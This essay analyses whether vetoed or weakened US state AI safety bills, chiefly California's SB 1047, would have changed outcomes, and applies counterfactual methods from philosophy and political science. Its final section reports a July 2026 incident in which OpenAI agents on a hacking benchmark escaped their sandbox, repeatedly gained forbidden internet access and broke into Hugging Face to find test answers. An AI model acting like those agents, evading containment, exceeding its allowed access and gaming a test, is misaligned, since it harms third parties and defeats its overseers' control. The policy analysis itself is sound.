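# Judging whether failed or weakened AI safety bills would have changed outcomes

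## The bills, their fate and the question being asked

Since 2024, lawmakers in several American states have written bills that would put safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governors vetoed some of these bills, and others became law only after legislators lowered the penalties or delayed the starting date. Supporters of a bill point to a later accident and argue that the bill would have prevented it, while opponents argue that it would have stunted the industry. Both sides are making a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened if a past event, here the fate of a bill, had gone differently.

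The most complete example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Debate over the bill revived in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with large fine-tunes (further-trained versions) of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write, publish and follow a safety protocol. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from specified causes, or comparably grave harm.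 From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

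State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and it split both the AI field and the Democratic Party. Among the best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it and Yann LeCun opposed it. The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* lists Elon Musk among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents. The AI company Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it and asked for national rules instead.

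Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, describe both sides' arguments over SB 1047. Opponents expected the bill to weaken American competitiveness, damage the open models that small developers depend on, and intrude on national security, a federal matter. Supporters replied that it mostly made binding the commitments developers had already made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that its standard of "reasonable care" echoed existing law. Kohler and Klaus agreed on the second point, because tort law, the court-made rules on liability for injury, already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do no harm. But the more SB 1047 restated what companies already owed or had promised, the less it would have burdened them and the less it would have changed.

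The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May. Wiener amended the bill in August, partly on industry advice, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The bill's 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly were six short of that, and the legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline. This history makes it easier to ask what would have happened otherwise, because the governor's signature alone would have made SB 1047 law.

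Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all to the size threshold. The bill classified models by cost and computing power rather than risk, and smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. A law aimed only at the largest systems could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model doing trivial work would have faced the same strict standards as one doing dangerous work. Newsom wrote that any such law had to rest on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He did not reject regulation itself, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepting that California might have to act alone.

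The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, doubted the stated reasons. Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line on the blog thezvi and argued that a bill covering small models too would have been more likely to be vetoed. Mowshowitz thought the real causes were worry about the effect on innovation, industry lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mix of these. The real reason matters because it affects which changes could have saved the bill. Redrafting the threshold might have been enough if the threshold was the true obstacle, but if the obstacle was the weight of the duties, only a milder version of SB 1047 had much chance of being signed. The bill Newsom signed a year later helps to decide between these readings.

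### From the veto to three state laws

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to prepare a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and favoured public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting adverse events.

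Two of the principles are directly relevant to the veto message. Bommasani and colleagues held that policymakers need not wait for observed harms and can also use modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They called threshold measures such as computing power imperfect but often necessary, and asked for ways to revise them over time. They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test, and in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

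Wiener also wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as building on the working group's recommendations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. This class of events is narrower than the one in SB 1047.

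The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The Center had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it was not a neutral judge, but the texts of the bills support the description. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audit. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's cap for a first harmful violation would have been about $10 million for a model just over the bill's cost threshold.

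SB 53 also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies its heaviest duties to an even smaller group of companies, regardless of whether their models do trivial or critical work. Newsom still signed it, so the objections to size and deployment cannot have been enough to cause a veto. This partly supports Mowshowitz's reading, but it does not show that lobbying was decisive, because by September 2025 the duties were lighter and Newsom had the evidence review he had asked for in his veto message.

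New York followed a similar course within a single bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, which objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to SB 53. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's law differs in giving a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

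Illinois then went further than California and New York. Its legislators modelled SB 315 on those states' laws and passed it 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the main novelty is that Illinois is the first state to make the largest developers pay for an independent audit every year. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would make subjective judgements without a national standard to guide them. California has since taken a less strict approach to outside assessment. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813, which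 Newsom signed in September 2026, as a voluntary framework.

Other AI bills besides SB 1047 also failed or were weakened before becoming law. The table lists three of them and their status in December 2026.

| Bill | What the stronger version contained | What happened to it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 | Stronger protections for children who use AI chatbots | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | Not law; Newsom signed SB 1119, on the same subject, on 10 September 2026 |
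| New York RAISE Act, before amendment | Penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Amendments cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, before amendment | A start in 2027 | Legislators moved the main duties back a year | Law; framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 |

The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

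Newsom vetoed AB 1064, as he had SB 1047, and in both cases a California law on the same subject followed within about a year. After the AB 1064 veto, Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative to restore the bill's provisions, and OpenAI filed an initiative of its own. Eleven months after the veto, Newsom signed SB 1119. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the law's requirements, which include risk assessments before release, a crisis protocol for suicidal users and a default limit of two hours a day for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the law. Whether the two vetoes hastened the later laws, delayed them or made no difference is a counterfactual question.

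### Why nobody can observe the answer

Let Y stand for whatever outcome is in dispute, for instance the number of serious break-ins by AI models during 2026. Let Y(1) be the value of Y in a world where the bill becomes law, and Y(0) its value in a world where it does not. The effect of the bill is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

After a veto, researchers can observe only Y(0), the outcome without the law. They can never measure Y(1), the outcome with it, because Newsom could not both sign and veto the same bill. If a bill becomes law, they can observe Y(1) but not Y(0). Statisticians call this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

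Medicine has the same problem, because a doctor cannot see how one patient would have fared both with a drug and without it. But researchers can give the drug to a random half of a thousand patients and compare the two groups. This estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], although the individual effects remain unknown. Researchers cannot do this for SB 1047, because there was one bill and one governor, and the companies concerned sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) similarly describes the three state laws together as a "de facto national compliance standard". Outcomes in a state without such a law are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if no state had one.

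For a single event such as the July 2026 breach, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The breach happened without SB 1047, so Y(0) = 1. With the bill in force, it would either have happened anyway, an effect of 0, or not have happened, an effect of −1. If p is the probability that the bill would have prevented the breach, the expected effect is −p. Someone who says SB 1047 "would have stopped" the breach is putting p close to 1, and someone who calls the bill irrelevant is putting it close to 0. Neither can check the answer, but each can give better or worse reasons for it, and a figure such as 0.1 is a respectable conclusion.

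AI developers were still subject to rules under Y(0). Tort law applied to them throughout. On the day the legislature passed SB 1047, as The San Francisco Standard noted, the federal government announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Anyone who claims SB 1047 would have helped has to show what it would have added to these measures. For a weakened law such as the RAISE Act, researchers will observe the outcome under the weaker text but not the outcome under the stronger one.

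Opponents of SB 1047 who predicted that it would drive developers away or cripple open models were also making a claim about Y(1), the unobserved outcome had the bill become law. The industry's growth since the veto does not confirm their prediction, because that growth is part of Y(0), the outcome without the bill. It would support their prediction only if there were also some reason to think that growth would have been slower under the bill.

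### Avoided harm and further regulation

On the day of the veto, Wiener called it "a missed opportunity for California to once again lead on innovative tech regulation" and added that "we are all less safe as a result". The first claim implies that the law would now be further along if the bill had been signed. The second implies that some injury, theft or accident would have been less likely. People on both sides of the debate tend to shift from one claim to the other, but the two concern different outcomes and need different evidence.

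For a question about harm, Y is an event or an amount of damage. Answering it takes the facts of the incident, the wording of the clauses that might have applied, and some idea of how the company would have behaved under them. For a question about regulation, Y might be the date when yearly independent audits become compulsory for the largest developers. The observed date is fairly clearly January 2028, in Illinois. SB 1047 would have made them compulsory in January 2026, so at face value the veto delayed them by two years.

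But a date in a bill is only a first guess at Y(1). A court might have suspended the audits, a later legislature might have postponed them, as Illinois did before its own law passed, or Congress might have displaced the whole statute. The veto also led to the working group, then to SB 53, and then to an Illinois law that passed the House without a vote against and with the support of OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. Other states might have copied the stricter law just as readily. Bommasani and colleagues recorded in mid-2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with yearly third-party audits, before Newsom had signed any such bill. The idea survived the veto, and a signature might have spread it faster, though it might also have hardened the industry's resistance elsewhere.

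More rules, or earlier ones, are better only if the harm they prevent outweighs the burdens they impose. Judging the veto therefore requires estimating its effect on harm as well as on regulation, and the two can easily differ. SB 1047 could have brought audits forward by two years without affecting the July 2026 breach. Or it could have made one company careful enough to avoid that breach, then provoked Congress into overriding every state law on AI safety. The veto could also have done harm in other ways, even if the bill would not have affected the breach.

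## Fix the text, the comparator and the outcome

The statement "SB 1047 would have made a difference" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a version of the bill, a comparator and an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar problem to W. V. Quine, who asked whether Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. Someone thinking of Caesar's brutality gives him modern weapons and answers "the bomb", while someone thinking of the weapons he actually had answers "catapults". Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, held that either answer can be right in a suitable context, but that nobody can give both at once. Similarly, two people who agree on every fact can disagree about whether SB 1047 would have mattered in July 2026 because they have different versions, comparators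 or outcomes in mind.

### The version of the bill

SB 1047 changed substantially during 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, an earlier draft would have created a new department, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee and enforce the rules. Lawmakers replaced it with the nine-member board. They also removed the attorney general's power to sue a company for negligent practices before a catastrophe, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to stop. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic wavered over an earlier version but came to favor the bill after lawmakers adopted its suggestions. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, and xAI supported it.

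The final text of SB 1047 is the right one for judging the veto, because it is the version Newsom received. An advocate who credits the bill with allowing negligence lawsuits before any harm occurred is describing an earlier draft.

Speakers also have to separate what they are supposing from what they are predicting, because adding a condition to a counterfactual can make a true statement false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a match that would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, "If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would have hired auditors in 2026" may be true, but it is probably false if we add that a judge then suspended the law. A critic who relies on that suspension has to give evidence that a judge would have ordered it.

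### The comparator

In a statement on the veto, Senator Wiener's office said that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This makes the comparator no law, so SB 1047 gets credit for every duty it contained. But Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener also called the bill "light-touch" and in line with companies' existing safety commitments. If those commitments are the comparator, the bill's main contribution would have been enforcement.

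"No law" is a fair comparator for SB 1047 in 2025, when California had no statute of this kind in force. It is the wrong one for July 2026, because SB 53 had by then applied for six months. Comparing SB 1047 with no law at that date means comparing two hypotheticals and leaving out what actually followed the veto.

Compared with SB 53, SB 1047 would not have added published safety plans or whistleblower protection, since SB 53 has versions of both. Any added effect would have come from the provisions that SB 53 dropped or weakened, including the duty to report incidents. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the July breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 1047 would therefore have required a report that SB 53 did not, provided that its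 own definition covered the breach.

This comparator is also changing. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that compulsory audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how Newsom reopened the subject before the next governor took over, with an order on 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order covered a "kill switch", outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. If California enacts these, the lasting difference between SB 1047 and its successor will shrink, and more of the veto's effect will have been to delay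 requirements rather than prevent them.

The final bill did less than the earlier draft because the amendments removed one of the attorney general's powers. That comparison is useful for deciding whether Wiener should have accepted the amendments, but it has no bearing on the veto.

Many opponents of SB 1047 preferred a federal law. KQED reported in 2024 that a House committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, all with uncertain prospects, and that nothing with the scope of SB 1047 had left any committee. A federal law may well have been the better policy, but Newsom vetoed the California bill and two years later the United States still had no comprehensive AI statute.

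### A ladder of outcomes

Some outcomes are much easier to establish than others. The table lists outcomes from easiest to hardest, and the odds in its last row are invented.

| Outcome | Example under SB 1047 | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A document published | A developer posts its safety protocol | The wording of the duty, and the document itself |
| An incident reported | The attorney general hears of a break-in within 72 hours | The bill's definitions, and proof of what the developer knew and when |
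| A practice changed | Engineers isolate a test system more strictly | Internal records, or the same developer's conduct under a similar law |
| A harm prevented | The Hugging Face breach does not happen | A reconstruction showing that the new practice would have blocked the agents |
| A catastrophe made less likely | The yearly risk of mass casualties falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200 | No single event; only models and forecasts |

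Each step adds an assumption, which makes the outcome harder to judge. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Levy (2015) points out that the probability of the final outcome in a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that SB 1047 would have been in force and applied to OpenAI's internal tests, a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would then have tightened the relevant safeguard, and a 30 per cent chance that the tighter safeguard would have stopped the agents. The chance that the bill would have prevented the breach by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. These figures are also made up, but they show how someone can think the early steps quite likely and still doubt the result.

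Even the lower steps need checking. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at its August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A published framework is easy to find, but checking whether engineers follow it requires evidence of what they do.

### Rules for a disciplined counterfactual

Having fixed the question, an analyst still has to imagine the alternative world without inventing a convenient one. Lewis held that a counterfactual is true if, among the possible worlds where its supposition is true, its consequence holds in those most like the actual world. For a supposition about a particular time, he described a method in which the analyst keeps history as it was until shortly before the change, makes the change with as little other disturbance as possible, and then lets events unfold under the actual laws of nature. Lewis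 thought this method too rigid for a general theory, since it rules out exceptions such as time travel by definition, but it suits a governor's decision on a known date.

The recipe rules out what Lewis called back-tracking, which is changing earlier events to explain the imagined one. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis allowed that some conversations invite this reasoning, but the ordinary reading keeps the quarrel. It would be the same mistake to reason that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 only if the industry had been friendlier, and then to imagine friendly companies complying with the law. On the ordinary reading, the companies that fought the bill in August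 2024 are still hostile when it becomes law.

But "closest" is imprecise. Kroedel and Huber (2014) argue in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* that combining several kinds of similarity into one overall ranking runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory. It shows that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In practice, it is safer to list the facts being held fixed than to assert that the imagined world is the closest.

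Political scientists turned to counterfactuals because they often have too few cases. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, treats them as a way to test causal hypotheses. Degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. For one bill and one variable, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support any causal conclusion. The analyst must therefore add cases, either real ones that resemble the first or an imagined one without the supposed cause. Fearon also notes that explaining why something happened means explaining why it happened *rather than* something else. The breach could be compared with no breach, a breach that OpenAI caught within the hour, or the same breach with a compulsory report to the state. SB 1047 might explain one of these contrasts but not the others.

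Fearon's main requirement is "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The supposed event must not bring other changes that would also affect the outcome, though the event itself can be unlikely. Fearon expected specific policy decisions to pass this test more easily than large forces such as nationalism, because leaders often consider several choices and one can imagine a different choice with little else changed. Fearon also warned against calling every necessary condition a cause. Pascal remarked that a shorter nose on Cleopatra might have changed the course of history, but her nose did not make the First World War any more likely than countless other possible futures. Similarly, even if SB 1047 would have stopped the breach, showing that the veto caused the breach takes a further argument.

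In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin turned such advice into six criteria, which Virmajoki (2020) goes through in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. The analyst should specify exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and should alter as few well-established facts as possible. The principles linking the change to its result should be compatible with each other and with the change, and should agree with established theory and statistical evidence. They should also have implications that can be tested in the real world. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting the Past* that few historians have considered making and testing explicit predictions.

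Virmajoki accepts most of this but distinguishes two easily confused questions: what would have happened if SB 1047 had become law, and what would have happened in the *most likely circumstances* in which it became law, which might include a different governor or a milder bill. Virmajoki also doubts that testing will ever rule out all but one theory, and would rather map the several histories that rival theories allow. For SB 1047, penalties might change how engineers work in one history and mostly produce paperwork in another.

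Levy wrote his version of the rules for case studies of single events, to curb what he calls "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support conclusions they already hold. Because statistical evidence rarely exists for such cases, he accepts documents showing what leaders intended. He trusts short-range predictions more than long ones, and he asks whether later events would have led back to the original outcome. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many historians treat as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam, the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. The same point applies to the Hugging Face breach. Since OpenAI disclosed it, the public has learned of other cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems without permission.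 Even if SB 1047 had prevented the July breach, a similar one could still have happened in 2026.

Levy's last rule is to test each counterfactual against a rival. Frank Harvey challenged the common assumption that the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had won the presidency in 2000. *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* (Podestà and Madia, 2025) summarises his case. Harvey traced the decisions that led to the invasion, found that they had broad support in both parties, and concluded that Gore would almost certainly have made the same ones. His conclusion is disputed, but his method is a good one for SB 1047. It would mean tracing the decisions inside OpenAI and asking which of them the law would have changed.

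### One way SB 1047 could have become law

A small change that would have made SB 1047 law is for Newsom to have let his deadline pass without acting. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. Supposing that the legislature overrode the veto would change too much, because a legislature with two thirds of both houses ready to defy the governor would also have defended the law more fiercely afterwards. The law firm Linklaters also thought an override "highly unlikely".

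This scenario is clear because it fixes the text, the date and the mechanism. It is harder to say whether it departs little enough from what happened. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, and he accepted that California might have to act alone. But eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and The San Francisco Standard counted London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, and the Democratic donor Ron Conway among the opponents. Wiener complained that he had not heard Newsom's views before the veto, so there is little public evidence of how close the decision was.

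Levy would count it as a small change to imagine a leader choosing an option they had overlooked by accident, but not one they had rejected because its drawbacks seemed too great or it seemed too politically dangerous. Newsom's veto looks more like the second case. He would have had to weigh the arguments differently to let the bill through, so the scenario is a bigger change than the legal mechanism makes it seem.

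It does better on cotenability, provided the analyst assumes that OpenAI still opposed the bill and Newsom still had doubts about it. If Newsom had merely hesitated, the companies, the legislature and Congress would have been the same on 1 October as they were the day before. But if he relented because OpenAI had dropped its opposition, OpenAI would also have complied more willingly, and the analyst would wrongly credit the law for that willingness.

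If Newsom had signed SB 1047 but kept his doubts about it, he would have appointed some of the members of the Board of Frontier Models, and he could have pressed for amendments in 2025, much as Hochul did in New York. By July 2026, SB 1047 might have looked much more like SB 53. The scenario therefore supports a claim about what developers would have published in 2025 well, but gives weaker support to a claim about a breach 22 months after the deadline.

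### The claims of September 2026

After the breach, Mission Local asked supporters and opponents of SB 1047 to look back on the veto. The table gives the most natural reading of what each assumed. Lofgren's entry also draws on her 2024 statement.

| Speaker | Text | Comparator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 | The law covers the breach |
| Nathan Calvin, Encode AI | Final SB 1047, especially its audits | SB 53 and voluntary investigations | Audits begin; companies must take more precautions |
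| Alex Bores, New York assemblyman | Any safety law passed in advance | No plan before an attack | A better response |
| Former OpenAI employee | SB 1047, with no clause singled out | The state laws that followed | Policy arrives about two years sooner |
| Ro Khanna, member of Congress | Any state bill | A proposed federal regulator | Control of the training method he blames |
| Zoe Lofgren, member of Congress | Any state bill | A federal framework based on data | None stated |
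| Newsom's office | SB 53, in place of SB 1047 | No law | A law exists and can be updated |

Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That claim is on the lower part of the ladder, and the bill's definitions can largely settle it. He also said that events had proved the bill's critics wrong to dismiss the risks as science fiction. The breach is good evidence that they misjudged how soon the danger would arrive, but they could still have been right that the bill would not have reduced it.

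Calvin said that with SB 1047 the state could have started setting up compulsory audits, and that companies would have had to take further measures to prevent such incidents. His point about scrutiny is strong, because the research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate the breach only with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confined them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its handling of the incident. A compulsory auditor would at least have had to check whether OpenAI was following its own protocol. But Calvin described an obligation to prevent incidents, and we would need further evidence to show that OpenAI would have met it.

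Bores argued that national security requires planning before an attack. This is a sound reason to legislate early, but it would support almost any safety law, and California already had one in July 2026. Bores also seems to doubt that legislation can keep up with AI. In early September, he, Wiener and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked AI companies to agree on their own safety pact because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

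The former OpenAI employee said that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". This is a claim about regulation, and whether it is true depends on the duty and the state. The audit dates in SB 1047 and the Illinois law are two years apart, but other duties arrived sooner, and California still does not require yearly audits of frontier developers. The employee also said the bill could have improved transparency and auditing, which is more cautious than saying it would have prevented the breach.

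Khanna and Lofgren both said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation works better at the federal level. He blamed the breach on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate it. Even if he is right about the cause, he was comparing SB 1047 with an institution that Congress had not created. To defend the veto this way, he would have to show that a California law would have made a federal one less likely or worse. Lofgren had said in 2024 that rules should rest on empirical data and come from Washington. That view of how to legislate is compatible with SB 1047 having reduced harm in the meantime.

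Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated as threats changed. Her reply answers Wiener's 2024 complaint that companies faced no binding restrictions, but not his 2026 complaint, because the governor's emergency office had already said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

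## Test whether the bill would have applied: the July 2026 OpenAI breach

Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the breach is easier to check than most counterfactuals, because the bill's text is public and OpenAI has published a dated account of what its models did. Checking it means asking whether each clause covers the company, the model, the activity and the date. A clause that doesn't cover all four would have had no effect, however serious the breach.

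### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which models try to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to see the models' full ability. It ran them as agents (models that act through software tools) inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few employees used and that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with full safeguards, played a smaller part.

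The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. They gained administrator-level access to some of its production systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other online services, according to a statement OpenAI first published on 21 July and later updated (OpenAI, 2026). Mission Local reported that 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and the breach caused no physical injury.

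| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent tries and fails to reach the internet through an internal software service |
| About 26 May | Agents get online, and an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents; they decide not to stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of the internal service, and take it offline |
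| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the link |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

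When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know who was responsible and had reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

### Whether the bill covered the models

SB 1047 set two size limits, 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. It measured cost at average cloud prices and adjusted the dollar limit for inflation from January 2026. OpenAI has not published the number of operations or the cost for either model, so outsiders have to estimate both.

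Suppose a training chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The roughly 69 million chip-hours would cost about $139 million. The speed and price are round assumptions, but the largest developers already had clusters of this size in 2025. A leading model from 2026 therefore probably exceeded both limits, though cheaper computing could keep a run of just over 10^26 operations below the cost limit.

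One remark at the August hearing raises some doubt about whether SB 1047 would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Bauer-Kahan says no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the legislature passed it in September 2025. If she meant the threshold of 10^26 operations, which SB 53 shares with SB 1047, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to be among the first models to cross it. She may instead have meant the level of harm that makes an incident reportable, which is how Mission Local understood her.

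The two bills also count operations differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. SB 1047 has no such rule, and its separate provision for fine-tunes applies only when the starting model is already covered. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10^26 under SB 53, which is over the threshold. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have argued that the initial run fell short and that the later training did not count. This difference matters more for recent models, because developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning than they did when Wiener drafted SB 1047.

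OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the bill would have covered both or neither. But if OpenAI made the research model by fine-tuning an existing covered model, its status would have depended on the compute and cost of the fine-tuning. A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million would have been a covered model in its own right. One that cost more than $10 million but used fewer operations would have been a "covered model derivative", which carried most of the same duties. A fine-tune costing less than $10 million seems to fit neither definition, which looks like a drafting mistake that a court might have had to fix.

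SB 1047 would probably have covered both models. An attorney general could have settled this by demanding OpenAI's training records, but the public cannot demand them.

### Whether the breach was an AI safety incident

The California Legislature defined an AI safety incident in SB 1047 as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in one of four ways:

- A covered model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request.
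- Someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls suffer a critical failure.
- Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

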